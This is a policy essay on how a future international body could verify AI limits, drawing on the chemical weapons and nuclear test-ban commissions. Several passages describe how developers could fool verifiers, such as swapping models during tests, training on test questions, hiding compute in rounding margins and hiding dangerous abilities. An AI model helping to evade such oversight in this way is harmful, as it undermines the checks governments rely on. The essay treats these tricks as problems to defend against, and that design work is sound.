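The chemical weapons commission adopted its draft confidentiality policy in July 1995, almost two years before the treaty took effect, and applied it to its own work. After a security study, the secretariat planned two separate computer networks. The OPCW Preparatory Commission describes one for confidential data, especially states' declarations, and another for administration and everything else. Someone who broke into the office email would therefore not reach the declarations.

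The design was sound, but Feakes reports that the electronic document system was not fully working when the treaty took effect and was still awaiting final certification in late 1998. The staff had to process every declaration on paper, without an automatic record of who had opened which document. An AI body should finish its secure network, and pay outsiders to attack it, before asking any company for secrets.

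### Who pays for a leak

Paragraphs 115 to 117 of the commission's final report list three questions its members had not settled:

- If the director-general waives the immunity of a staff member who has seriously breached confidentiality, which countries can prosecute, and what happens if several want to?
- How should national law apply to other people or companies that leak information?
- Who should compensate the victim for its losses?

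Suppose a Canadian inspector based in The Hague sells a German company's production method to a buyer in Singapore. Four countries could have an interest in prosecuting, but perhaps none has a law that covers the case. The Confidentiality Annex exempts the OPCW from liability for leaks by its staff. The German company would have to sue the inspector, who is unlikely to have enough money to cover the loss.

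The treaty also provides for a panel to settle disputes over confidentiality, but the commission left the panel's appointment to the first conference. The panel now exists, and members revised its operating procedures as recently as November 2022, according to OPCW's *Confidentiality Commission*.

These gaps are wider for an interim body. The CWC required its parties to protect confidential information they received from the OPCW, but this duty did not bind signatories before the treaty was in force. The commission could make its staff sign secrecy agreements and dismiss those who broke them, but its draft policy could not make a government punish an official who passed on another country's secrets.

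This did little harm in The Hague, because the commission received no declarations and the real secrets came after the treaty took effect. An interim AI body that tested its methods in working data centres would be in a worse position, because it would see company secrets years before members had any treaty duty to protect them.

Members could sign a separate, binding secrecy agreement and receive confidential results only after passing laws that punish leaks. The body's contract with each company could name the courts that would hear a claim and cap what the body would pay. But if a stolen model cost $1 billion to replace, full compensation would use up more than seven years of a budget the size of the test-ban commission's. The body could insure against damage to a few chips, but it should try never to hold a company's model.

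### Managed access at a chemical plant

The CWC already lets countries protect secrets during inspections through a procedure called managed access. If one government suspects that another country's pesticide factory is making a nerve agent and demands a challenge inspection, the host may hide what is irrelevant, as long as the inspectors can still find out whether the state is complying.

1. When the inspectors enter the country, officials examine their instruments to make sure they have brought only approved equipment.
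2. The factory's staff lock away unrelated papers, cover sensitive control panels and log off computers.
3. The host may ask the inspectors to visit a limited number of buildings, say four out of 20. The inspectors choose which four, so the host cannot steer them away from a particular one.
4. The inspectors look for signs of nerve agent production, such as corrosion-resistant reactors and unusually strong ventilation. In exceptional cases the host may admit only one of them to a room.
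5. They take samples. A full chemical reading might give away the pesticide's formula, so the instrument's software reports only whether a banned chemical or one of its breakdown products is present.
6. The host notes what the instruments have recorded, but cannot use this right to stop the inspectors from reporting relevant findings.
7. The inspectors write a report containing only facts relevant to compliance. Sensitive site plans can stay in a locked cabinet at the factory for the next visit.

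The host may refuse to open a room, but it has to make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in another way. It could let them look in from the doorway, for example, or show them production records. The officials who accompany the inspectors have to support the inspection while protecting secrets. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention tells its escorts to ensure that the inspection follows its mandate and to protect the factory's confidential information.

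The chemical weapons commission's experts did some of the groundwork for steps 5 and 6. They recommended "present/absent" software for infrared instruments in most uses outside weapons sites, and said the host must be able to see what an instrument had collected.

A yes-or-no instrument can miss anything its designers did not list. The Novichok nerve agents were not on the CWC's lists of chemicals when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018, and members added them only the following year. An instrument set to look only for listed chemicals would have missed the agent. An AI evaluation limited to agreed questions could miss a new danger in the same way, so inspectors need some right to ask unplanned questions.

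### What an AI inspection could expose

| Secret | What a leak could do | What the verifier needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Let a thief run the model and remove its safeguards | Whether the model it tested is the one in use |
| Training methods | Help a rival train an equally good model with less computing power | How much computing a run used |
| Customer data | Expose private conversations and business documents | Whether the chips were serving customers or training a model |
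| Hazardous test results | Show an attacker what a model can help with, and how to ask | Whether the model crossed an agreed threshold |
| Security flaws | Let an attacker in before the company fixes them | Whether the company has fixed them |

A data centre might run government intelligence work whose existence is classified. Inspectors would have to account for the chips doing that work without learning which agency was using them.

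AI inspectors should avoid handling model weights at all, because stolen weights are easier to use than a stolen chemical process. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. A thief could rent enough chips to run the model, whereas someone who stole a chemical process would still need a factory. For chemical inspectors, a locked cabinet at the plant and strict reporting rules may be enough protection.

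### Learning one fact without the rest

The simplest method is to test a model on the company's premises. The evaluators bring their questions, the company keeps its weights, and only the scores leave the building. But if the company runs the test on its own computer, it could secretly substitute a safer model, or copy the questions and train its next model to pass.

A trusted execution environment, which is a sealed area of a chip, could address both problems. The company loads its encrypted weights into it, and the evaluators load their encrypted questions. The chip then signs a statement identifying the program it is running, so both sides can check that the program will release only the score.

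Companies already sell chips with sealed environments, but the host has the chip in its own building and can attack it physically. In October 2025, American researchers showed that they could extract secret keys from the sealed environments of Intel and AMD processors by connecting equipment costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory. A government could do much more. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) recommends signed logs of training runs and sealed environments to protect weights, but acknowledges that older hardware and checks on a very large number of chips remain practical problems. Gomes also raises concerns about civil liberties, since a system that records what chips are doing could be used against their ordinary users.

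Another method is a **cryptographic commitment**, which lets a company lock in its records now and reveal them later. A standard program turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, usually 64 characters long. Nobody can practically reconstruct the file from the fingerprint, and changing even one character of the file gives a completely different fingerprint. If the company gives the verifier fingerprints of its training records during a run, it cannot rewrite those records undetected when the inspectors arrive.

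Short records need extra protection. If a company committed only to its number of chips, a number between one and a million, a laptop could make the fingerprint of every possible number within seconds and find the match. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to the record before making the fingerprint.

The mathematics behind fingerprints is mature, and banks and software companies rely on it. But a fingerprint proves only that a record has not changed since the company made it. The record could have been false from the start, so the verifier still has to compare it with what the chips did.

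To check compliance without exposing secrets, the verifier needs equipment both sides trust. Inspectors fear that the host has rigged the device, and the host fears that it records more than it displays. From 1996 to 2002, American, Russian and IAEA specialists developed instruments that would measure plutonium from a weapon but show only a red or green light. The three parties never put the instruments into use, but they showed that rivals could design them together.

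Random selection would help with AI equipment. Suppose the two sides buy ten identical monitoring devices, and the inspectors pick five at random to take apart before installing the rest. If the host had rigged three of the ten, the inspectors would have a 92 per cent chance of picking at least one rigged device, though they would still have to recognise the tampering. The host could also dismantle some devices to look for hidden transmitters.

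Baker and colleagues found that, for AI, most of this equipment was still at the research stage in 2025. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a secure processor could save snapshots of a chip's memory and compare them with the declared work. If this worked, inspectors would not have to see the memory.

### Checking a training run against a limit

Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than 10²⁵ operations. A company declares a run of 8 × 10²⁴ operations on 10,000 chips. If each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run will take 1.6 million seconds, or about 444 hours.

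| Step | What the company sees | What the verifier sees | What other governments see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The company declares the run | Its own code, data and weights | The number of chips, the dates and the planned total | That a run will take place |
| 2. It commits to its records every hour | The full records | 444 fingerprints | Nothing new |
| 3. A sealed cluster repeats 20 of the hours | Which hours the verifier chose | "Match" or "no match", and the number of operations | Nothing new |
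| 4. The company accounts for its remaining chip time | Its customers' jobs | How many chip-hours went to customers or stood idle | Nothing new |
| 5. The verifier reports | The report on its own run | The full result | "Under the limit", "over the limit" or "not confirmed" |

In step 2, the company saves a copy of the model every hour, along with the code and data that will produce the next copy, and sends the verifier a fingerprint. The verifier chooses the 20 hours at random after the run has finished, so the company cannot know in advance which records the verifier will check.

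For step 3, the two sides have installed 500 chips in a locked room at the data centre. The company loads the saved copy for each chosen hour, and these chips check it against the fingerprint and repeat that hour's training. If other, undeclared chips had contributed to the model, repeating the declared work would not turn one saved copy into the next. The 500 chips would need 20 hours to repeat one hour's work by 10,000 chips, so all 20 samples would take 400 hours, or about 17 days. If a tenth of the hourly records were false, the chance that the sample included at least one of them would be about 88 per cent.

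The copies will rarely match exactly, because chips round numbers slightly differently and the differences grow as training continues. The cluster therefore has to allow a small margin of difference, and a cheating company might try to hide something within that margin. A faulty chip could also cause a false alarm. After a mismatch, the verifier should rerun that hour of training. If the mismatch recurs, a few vetted inspectors could examine the code in the locked room.

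The verifier should always check the first hour as well. Otherwise a company could start from a model it had secretly trained elsewhere, and every later hour would match even though the total was far over the limit. To rule this out, the sealed cluster can confirm that the first set of weights was random.

Step 4 is necessary because the declared run took only 444 of the 720 hours in a 30-day month. In the other 276 hours, the same chips could perform another 5 × 10²⁴ operations. If the company used those hours to continue training the model, the total would reach 13 × 10²⁴ operations, well over the limit. The verifier can find out whether the chips were serving customers without reading their messages, for example by restricting the data links between groups of chips.

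Nobody outside the company sees the weights, the code or the training data during this process. But governments would have to accept a three-word answer from a machine that few of them understood, and the dispute at the OPCW suggests that some would ask for more. Letting their engineers help build the sealed cluster and try to break it would probably reassure them more than a longer report.

An interim body could rehearse all five steps with a small model whose weights, code and training data were already public, so a leak from the cluster would expose no secrets. Companies would have good reason to refuse to use the cluster for a secret model until it had passed several such trials.

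### The verifier as a target

An organisation with access to the secrets of every major AI company would be an obvious target for spies. Spies have already targeted the OPCW. In April 2018 the Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers with Wi-Fi hacking equipment in a car parked beside its headquarters. The OPCW was then working on the Salisbury poisoning, which Britain blamed on Russia. The Dutch government expelled the four men, and in October it made the case public. Russia denied the accusation.

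This is a strong argument against collecting model weights in one place, even in a well-guarded building. It applies much less to the process described above, because a thief could not rebuild the model from 444 stolen fingerprints.

The body would still hold some sensitive information. A register of every large data centre, for example, would help a government decide which ones to sabotage. The OPCW recognises in its policy that staff can combine sources into something more sensitive than any one of them, as with a chip register. The body could keep each country's entries on separate systems and let most staff see only regional totals. For hazardous test results, it could store only the pass or fail and leave the details in a locked cabinet at the company, as chemical inspectors do with site plans.

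The monitoring devices are another risk, because an attacker could use them to get into the data centres.

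## Whether a system designed early still works when the treaty starts

The test-ban treaty lists its 321 monitoring stations by type and location, in tables that negotiators finished in 1996. Members can change the tables only after the treaty enters into force, so the commission in Vienna has spent thirty years building a network it has no power to redesign. This has done less harm than one might expect, because nuclear explosions shake the ground the same way they did in 1996. AI changes much faster, so a limit or test that made sense when governments signed an AI treaty could be nearly useless by the time it took effect.

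### The station list

If the commission learns that a station would work better elsewhere, the resolution published by CTBTO allows it only to recommend the change to the first conference of parties. After that, the treaty text in CTBTO (2023) provides two ways to make changes.

Adding a new kind of monitoring, such as satellites, requires a full amendment. A majority of all parties must vote for it, no party may vote against it, and every state that voted for it must then ratify it. A government can block an amendment by voting against it, or by voting for it and never ratifying it, according to an analysis hosted by FAS.

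Moving a station or changing the number of stations is easier, provided the states directly affected agree:

1. The secretariat evaluates the proposal within 60 days of receiving it.
2. The Executive Council makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
3. If the council is in favour, the change passes unless a party objects within the next 90 days.
4. If a party objects, the next conference decides, by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus.

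The rules for on-site inspections have no such shortcut. For example, only a full amendment could raise the 1,000-square-kilometre limit on the area inspectors may search.

So far the network has been accurate enough for that limit. *Sustainment of the International Monitoring System* (Pérez Campos, 2025) shows that the network narrowed the location of North Korea's first test, in 2006, to an area of 880 square kilometres when 53 per cent of its facilities were installed. For the 2017 test the area was 109 square kilometres, though that explosion was also much larger and so easier to locate.

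### What the commission could change

The treaty leaves most technical details to operational manuals, which are not part of the treaty. For example, the treaty specifies where an infrasound station must be, and the manual sets how well it must perform. Once the treaty is in force, the secretariat will be able to change the manuals with the Executive Council's approval. For now the manuals are drafts, and engineers can replace a 1990s seismometer with a better one without any parliament having to ratify the change.

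The drafters also made allowances for noble gas detection, which was not ready. An underground explosion may trap radioactive particles in the rock while xenon, a noble gas, seeps out. All 80 radionuclide stations must detect particles, but only 40 must detect noble gases when the treaty takes effect. The commission recommends which 40, and the parties will decide later how to equip the rest. According to CTBTO, 32 of the 40 systems were in place at the end of 2025, and 26 had been certified.

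Better noble gas detectors have since arrived, but slowly. CTBTO describes four new models, each of which has to pass at least a year of testing. *Perspective for SPALAX-NG improvement* (Couchaux, 2025) reports that the French model was certified in 2021. In August 2025, only one of the four models was in certified operation, at four stations, and CTBTO expected to install the others soon.

Software development has been slow too, although the treaty doesn't specify the software. The third phase of rewriting the programs that process seismic and sound signals began in December 2018. In 2025 experts from 25 national data centres were still testing the version that analysts would use.

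The biggest problem is old equipment. A CTBTO survey of station operators found that most systems had been running for more than 16 years. In *The development of a long term strategy for the sustainment*, Perez Campos and Grobbelaar (2025) classify 36 per cent of stations as needing replacement or rebuilding. They warn that spare parts are running low and that stations of similar age could fail together. They also describe a "critical funding gap" but give no figure. Both work for the organisation that would spend the money, but the survey supports what they say about the equipment's age.

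The commission has spent about $558 million on installing and upgrading stations since 1997. That is roughly four times what its experts expected the remaining equipment to cost, although the total includes upgrades and decades of inflation. If rebuilding the network cost the same amount and the new equipment lasted 20 years, members would need to set aside about $28 million a year, or a fifth of the 2025 budget.

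The treaty also requires host countries to pay for maintaining the 120 auxiliary seismic stations, and the commission's regular budget covers little beyond authenticating and sending the data. In 2024 these stations delivered 84 per cent of their expected data, the lowest share of any station type, though the underwater-sound stations did only slightly better. Members are now discussing what to do about the auxiliary stations.

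### Lists of chemicals and a ban by purpose

The CWC lists chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with few uses except as weapons, such as sarin. Schedule 2 covers more useful chemicals that still pose a significant risk, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in large quantities. The schedules determine what states must declare and how often inspectors visit.

The ban covers any toxic chemical that someone makes or keeps for a prohibited purpose, whether or not it is listed in the schedules. The Novichok agent used in the 2018 Salisbury attack was therefore already illegal as a weapon. A Soviet chemist had publicly revealed the Novichok programme in 1992, before the treaty opened for signature.

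Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of these agents in October 2018. The Executive Council backed the proposal in January 2019, but an objection sent it to the full conference. In November the conference adopted it by consensus, along with a Russian proposal to add further chemicals. These were the first chemicals members had added to the schedules. The changes took effect in June 2020, 20 months after the first proposal and 27 months after the attack.

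Production methods change as well. A factory must be declared if it makes more than 200 tonnes a year of unlisted organic chemicals by synthesis. The OPCW's scientific advisers have argued that "synthesis" should include production by microbes, though some members had not read it that way. Small continuous-flow reactors are also a concern because they can make dangerous chemicals without the large equipment that inspectors look for.

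Like quantity limits on nerve agents, compute limits use size as an imperfect sign of danger. Compute limits also go out of date, because the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls every year, while the lethal dose of a nerve agent stays the same.

### A compute limit after four years

Suppose governments sign a treaty that bans training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, used the same threshold to decide which developers had to report their models. If the treaty took 4.3 years to enter into force, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did, developers would meanwhile find ways to train equally capable models with less computing power.

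Estimates of how quickly this happens vary widely. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the computing power needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in early 2025 that the yearly factor was about 4.

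The table shows how small a run could match the original limit after 4.3 years, and how many H100 chips could complete that run in 100 days if each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.

| Fall each year | Fall over 4.3 years | Operations needed | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10²⁶ | 23,000 |
| 1.8-fold | 13-fold | 8 × 10²⁴ | 1,900 |
| 3-fold | 110-fold | 9 × 10²³ | 210 |
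| 4-fold | 390-fold | 2.6 × 10²³ | 60 |
| 6-fold | 2,200-fold | 4.5 × 10²² | 10 |

Inspectors would be looking for a large data centre at signature, but four years later they might be looking for a single room. If the number of chips needed fell sixfold a year, ten would be enough by then, fewer than the 16 that Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep outside a monitored facility.

The last row is probably too pessimistic. The Epoch estimate measures how well models predict text, not how well they help someone build a weapon, and some of the savings may appear only in very large runs. But the estimate also leaves out some shortcuts, such as training a small model on a larger one's answers. Even at the slowest rate in the table, developers could match the banned models with less than a tenth of the permitted computing power.

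Scher and Thiergart would prefer governments to approve AI development using a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, but they think researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough for this.

### Tests that become too easy

Evaluations can go out of date even faster. METR, a research organisation, measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. In May 2026 it said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, but could not say how much longer.

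FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was meant to stay difficult for years. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version with slightly fewer problems, and Epoch had declared the tier saturated.

If each evaluation stayed useful for 14 months, a body preparing a treaty for 4.3 years would be on its fourth evaluation by the time the treaty took effect. Testing each one for a year, as the test-ban commission requires for new equipment, would take up most of those 14 months. An AI body should therefore always have the next evaluation in development and keep the questions secret.

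An old test can still be useful if the treaty's limit is well below the highest level of ability the test can measure. If a treaty bans any model that can complete a particular cyberattack, inspectors can use the same exercise for years, provided developers haven't trained their models to hide the ability. But if every new model passes and governments want to permit some of them, they can't use the test to decide which.

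### Keeping the rules current

An AI treaty could put its compute limit in a technical annex that members can change without a full amendment. The European Union's AI Act works this way. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, but the European Commission can change that figure unless the European Parliament or the member states object within three months. Either can extend the deadline by another three months.

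The test-ban treaty's simpler procedure would be too slow for updating a limit on training compute. Even if no one objected, a change could take 180 days to pass and would normally take another 180 to take effect. If the compute needed for training fell to a third each year, the new limit would be about three times too high on its first day. If the delay were as long as the one for the Novichok agents, the limit would be about six times too high.

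Drafters could avoid repeated votes by making the limit fall automatically, for example threefold a year from signature. After 4.3 years, the limit would be 9 × 10²³. If the true rate were sixfold a year, that limit would be 20 times too high. If the rate were 1.8-fold, the limit would be nine times too low, and the treaty would ban runs that its drafters meant to allow. Members would therefore still need to correct the schedule each year.

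An interim body could supply the evidence for those corrections by measuring each year how much computing power it needed to match the same small reference model using the latest methods. A run of 10²³ operations would cost about $110,000 at $2 per chip-hour, so the body could afford several. The results would probably understate progress, because companies keep their best methods secret.

A limit based on what a model can do would last longer than any numerical limit. Like the chemical weapons ban, it would cover dangerous systems that nobody had thought to list. But inspectors can't measure a model's abilities before it exists, whereas they can count chips while a company is still training it. The best combination is a permanent ban on specified dangerous abilities and an adjustable compute limit for deciding which training runs to inspect.

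Equipment needs a replacement schedule too, with money set aside from the start. The body should also buy little of it early. If the world's AI computing capacity doubled every year, the chips in use at signature would provide 5 per cent of that capacity 4.3 years later, even if nobody retired any. Monitoring devices that worked only with those chips would miss the rest. A few hundred devices would be enough to train inspectors and learn how people might cheat, and most of those skills would carry over to new hardware.

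Any equipment the body buys should be easy to repair. The CTBTO has tested a connector that lets engineers remove one part of an underwater-sound station without disturbing the others, and is considering fully modular designs for the next generation of stations. AI monitors could have replaceable parts and software that both sides could inspect before each update.

### Who may change the limit

Governments might worry that flexible rules would let the verifier change the treaty's terms after they had ratified it. The test-ban treaty reduces this risk because its simpler procedure for technical changes cannot be used to change the ban itself. The secretariat can evaluate a technical change but cannot vote on it. However, two thirds of the parties voting can bind a party that objects, and the same majority decides whether a change counts as technical. A government that lost the vote could withdraw,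 but it would have to give six months' notice and claim that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk.

That is acceptable for moving a seismometer. But lowering a compute limit from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ could stop a company from training its next model, even though the limit also looks like a technical detail. The many members without large AI developers would lose nothing.

The treaty's main text should therefore limit how far members can change the number without a full amendment. For example, they could lower it by at most a factor of six in any year, never below 10²³, and only if the annual measurements supported the change. The United States and China would probably also insist that any change require the consent of both. Either could then keep an outdated number in place by refusing, so the automatic reduction should continue unless both agreed to stop it.

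Members could choose new test questions and monitoring equipment by a simpler vote, as long as these didn't give inspectors access to anything new. For instance, a device that reads a chip's memory should need the same approval as a new right of inspection, even if it fits in the same socket as the device it replaces.

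## When an interim body lasts for decades or takes on new functions

The chemical weapons commission handed over to the OPCW in May 1997, a little over four years after it began. The test-ban commission in Vienna had been running for thirty years by November 2026, and nobody knows when it will finish. The difference is mainly due to the two treaties' entry-into-force rules and how much the great powers wanted each ban. The delay has given the test-ban commission time to take on work that has little to do with nuclear tests, such as helping to warn of tsunamis.

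### Why one treaty started and the other has not

The Chemical Weapons Convention could take effect without the United States, which gave the United States a reason to ratify quickly. If a country had not ratified by the day the treaty took effect, it would have no seat on the OPCW's Executive Council, none of its citizens could serve as OPCW inspectors, and its chemical companies would later lose some of their trade with members. The US Senate approved the treaty five days before that date, by 74 votes to 26.

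The test ban treaty cannot take effect until all 44 named states have ratified it, so a government that stays out misses nothing. Carlson (2019), in *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, recounts that the United States proposed a waiver during the negotiations. Once the five recognised nuclear-weapon states had ratified, a majority of the ratifiers could have called a conference to decide whether to bring the treaty into force without the rest. Britain opposed the idea, and the treaty has no such clause. Carlson partly blames this for the delay, but the waiver would not have helped so far, because the United States and China have still not ratified.

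The list is also longer than it needed to be. Carlson points out that 35 of the 44 are states without nuclear weapons, which have already given up the right to test under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Egypt and Iran are two of these 35, so they are holding up a ban on tests they have already promised not to conduct.

A lower threshold might not have been enough, though. In 1985, the US Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the country's chemical weapons, so the convention mainly required the United States to do what it was already doing. No nuclear power had decided to give up its nuclear weapons, and a test ban makes it harder to develop new ones.

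The US Senate rejected the test ban by 51 votes to 48 in October 1999. Approval needed 67 votes, and only four Republicans voted in favour. President Obama wanted to try again but put a missile and warhead treaty with Russia first, and that took longer than he expected. Johnson (2013), in *Embedding the CTBT in norms, law and practice*, still thought Obama could win the vote early in his second term. Obama never asked the Senate to vote again, and in 2018 the Trump administration said it would not seek ratification.

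Several other governments say they are waiting for another country to ratify first. Chinese officials told Johnson in 2012 that China would ratify once it was clear that the United States would. They had considered going first, but feared that American politicians would take Chinese ratification for granted and give nothing in return. Indian officials wanted both countries to ratify before India reopened the question, and Pakistan was waiting for India. These conversations are old, and diplomats can easily say they are waiting without meaning it. If these officials were sincere, about 20 American senators have held up ratification by four countries.

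War has since made the Middle Eastern ratifications less likely. Mehr News Agency's *Iran slams silence towards US attacks on its nuclear sites* reports that Iran's representative told the commission's 67th session that attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 and 2026 could further delay entry into force.

### Has the ban worked anyway?

The treaty's supporters can argue that it already achieves most of its purpose. IPPNW, an international doctors' movement against nuclear weapons, describes the treaty in *30 years later* (2026) as functioning because its signatories comply with it. AP reports more than 2,000 nuclear tests before 1996 and fewer than a dozen since. Weapons scientists in several countries suggested to Johnson that the treaty had held back political pressure for more tests.

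But the Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992, all before the treaty negotiations began. The end of the Cold War is a better explanation than the treaty for why they stopped, though the treaty may help explain why they have not started again. In 2014, 104 states endorsed a statement that called the halt in testing "a de facto international norm" but also described it as fragile. Carlson doubts that the norm has become binding customary law, since a government that refrains from testing only as a matter of policy can change that policy.

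The monitoring network may also help preserve the duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. That duty stops binding a state that has ratified if entry into force is unduly delayed. In Carlson's opinion, even a 22-year delay was not necessarily undue, partly because the commission was advancing the treaty's purpose in the meantime. American politicians have disputed whether the underlying rule binds the United States at all.

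A working commission may make ratification seem unnecessary. The United States has not ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but it receives data from the treaty's monitoring network and has a seat on the preparatory commission in Vienna. This arrangement has lasted nearly thirty years, though Carlson reports an argument that the United States cannot reasonably expect it to continue forever.

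The commission cannot give any government the right to inspect. In early 2026 the United States accused China of a very small nuclear test in June 2020 at Lop Nur, its former test site. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), neither the commission's data nor other seismologists' data settle the matter. If the treaty had been in force, the United States could have asked for an inspection within weeks, while any radioactive gas was still detectable. An inspection now would find much less, even if China agreed to one.

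The 1999 vote is poor evidence that a working verification system reduces the pressure to ratify, because the commission had not yet certified a single station. Opponents argued, among other things, that nobody could verify the ban. The network is now nearly complete, yet no president has sent the treaty back for another vote. An interim AI body could likewise show that a limit can be verified and still face opponents who object for other reasons.

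Russia's behaviour supports both readings. It revoked its ratification in 2023 to match the United States, and a few weeks later completed the last of its 32 monitoring facilities. Floyd told Kommersant that he visited the new station in early 2026 and that Russia operates its stations and sends their data to Vienna. Russian experts also took part in the Namibian exercise. The technical work therefore continued despite a serious political setback. But Russia also kept its seat, its vote and its access to everyone else's data, so it lost almost nothing by revoking its ratification.

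The testing threats are harder to interpret. In October 2025 Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) notes that the department does not test nuclear weapons, and that nobody knew whether Trump meant explosions or missile launches. Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, replied that Russia would resume testing only if the United States did so first. According to the Arms Control Association, no state was openly violating the ban a year later.

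The norm against testing may have restrained them, but fear of starting a new round of tests would also have been enough. Trump may also never have meant explosive tests. The commission would very probably detect a large secret test, but detection does little to stop a president who wants to test openly.

Some of the missing reassurance may come from outside the treaty. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported in October that the Trump administration was pushing for the two countries to visit each other's nuclear sites. Campaigners had proposed voluntary measures at test sites as early as 2005, but some governments called the idea premature at the time.

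The test-ban commission's thirty-year history cannot show whether it delayed its own treaty, because there is no second test ban without a monitoring network to compare it with. The chemical weapons ban differed in its threshold for entry into force, its purpose and its support in the Senate. Without the commission, governments might have ratified the test ban sooner to get the data, or the treaty might have collapsed by 2010. An AI limit might not survive a similar wait. Most nuclear powers had already stopped testing when the commission started work, whereas AI companies would still be training larger models while an AI body prepared to check them.

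### New work in Vienna

Mission creep is the gradual growth of an organisation's work beyond the purpose its members gave it. The test-ban commission has plenty of time and a worldwide network of sensors, so it is an obvious candidate. These are its main activities beyond building and running the verification system, with figures from CTBTO:

| Activity | Scale by 2025 | Relation to the original task |
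|---|---|---|
| Tsunami warning | 21 arrangements with 20 countries, using data from about 120 stations | A second use for data the stations already collect |
| Scientific access | 225 contracts since 2011, giving researchers from 33 countries free data | A second use, though outside scientists may also improve the methods |
| Training | More than 12,700 station operators and national data-centre staff since 1999 | Mostly necessary for verification |
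| Promoting the treaty | Contact with virtually every state between 2023 and 2025 | Supports entry into force, but is not one of the resolution's two stated purposes |

After the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, the commission agreed on terms for sharing data with warning centres, which confirm that the data help them issue warnings faster. This is the best kind of new function because members approved it, the stations were already recording the signals, and the commission doesn't have to judge anyone.

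Tracking radioactivity after the Fukushima accident in March 2011 was more awkward. The stations followed radioactive particles around the northern hemisphere, a task very close to the one they were built for. But the commission supplies its data to member states, so it could not simply publish everything for a worried public. National institutes provided some of the missing information. Austria's weather service, for example, used the network's measurements to estimate how much radioactivity had escaped. An AI body should decide in advance whom it may warn if it finds an urgent danger unrelated to the treaty.

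Training analysts hardly counts as mission creep, because many member states with access to the data would be unable to check the commission's findings without them. In 2025, 34 of the 187 member states still had no access.

Promotion is harder to judge. NTI's *CTBTO Preparatory Commission* lists it among the commission's main tasks, and voluntary gifts pay for a significant part of the outreach. The campaign has had some success in winning ratifications. Floyd led a mission to Tonga in May 2025, and Tonga ratified the following year. Thirteen African states have ratified since September 2009, according to figures a Moroccan diplomat presented in Vienna (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Essais nucléaires*, 2026). However, none of them is among the 44 states that must ratify before the treaty can take effect. The last of those to ratify was Indonesia, in 2012.

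The worst disputes over money and purpose have been about the commission's original tasks, namely the stations and the inspections. Carlson reports that some members questioned whether the commission should routinely share station data before the treaty is in force. He thinks it should, because analysts need practice with real events.

The civil uses probably help the commission survive these disputes, since a government with little interest in nuclear weapons still gets something for its contribution. Johnson doubts that such benefits would win over many American senators. The civil uses also make the commission harder to close, because 20 countries would still want the tsunami data even if its members gave up on the test ban.

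### How an AI body could outgrow its purpose

Reusing an AI body's data would be riskier than sharing seismometer data with a tsunami centre, which harms nobody. If the United States used the body's chip register to enforce its export restrictions, Chinese companies would stop registering their chips. Any new use of the data should therefore require the consent of whoever supplied them. The body's tests could create larger problems.

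The body could become a licensing office without anyone passing a licensing law. Suppose it offers to test new models before release, and large customers and insurers start asking for the results. Companies soon feel they cannot launch without a test. If 40 companies apply in a year and the body can test only 25 models, its waiting list determines which products reach the market. The best response is to keep the body's tests separate from release decisions. It could report what a model did, as the test-ban commission reports what its instruments recorded, without recommending whether to sell it. A government that wants licences can create them under its own laws and give companies a right of appeal. Insurers could still ask for the results, so the body should also choose which models to test based on what it can learn from them, not the order in which companies apply.

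A body that writes tests could easily become a standard setter. Small countries have few people who can evaluate advanced AI, so their regulators would have good reason to copy a test that experts from 30 governments had already discussed. Companies would then design their models to pass it. A draft test meant for trials could become law in several countries before the treaty's members had voted on it, and the body might hesitate to replace a poor test that many people relied on.

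Common methods save work and make results comparable, but governments might use a test to measure something it was not designed for. For instance, a test of whether a model can break into a power station's network does not show whether the model gives safe medical advice. Each published method should state what it was designed to measure, what it misses and when the body will next review it.

Companies would probably try to use the body for reassurance before governments asked it to issue licences. A company whose model failed to complete one dangerous task could advertise that international experts had tested the model and found no danger. The body would need that company's cooperation for the next trial, so its staff might be reluctant to contradict the advertisement. The body could make companies agree not to use its name in marketing, and publish a correction if they did. A correction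 might lead a company to stop volunteering, but that would harm the body less than becoming known for approving models it had barely tested.

Governments could misuse it in the same way. A president could cite the country's seat on the body as evidence of responsible behaviour while refusing to negotiate any limit. The body could respond by publishing an annual list of what each member had allowed it to test, including members that had allowed nothing. But embarrassment is a weak penalty, and the body's staff could do less about this form of mission creep than about any other.

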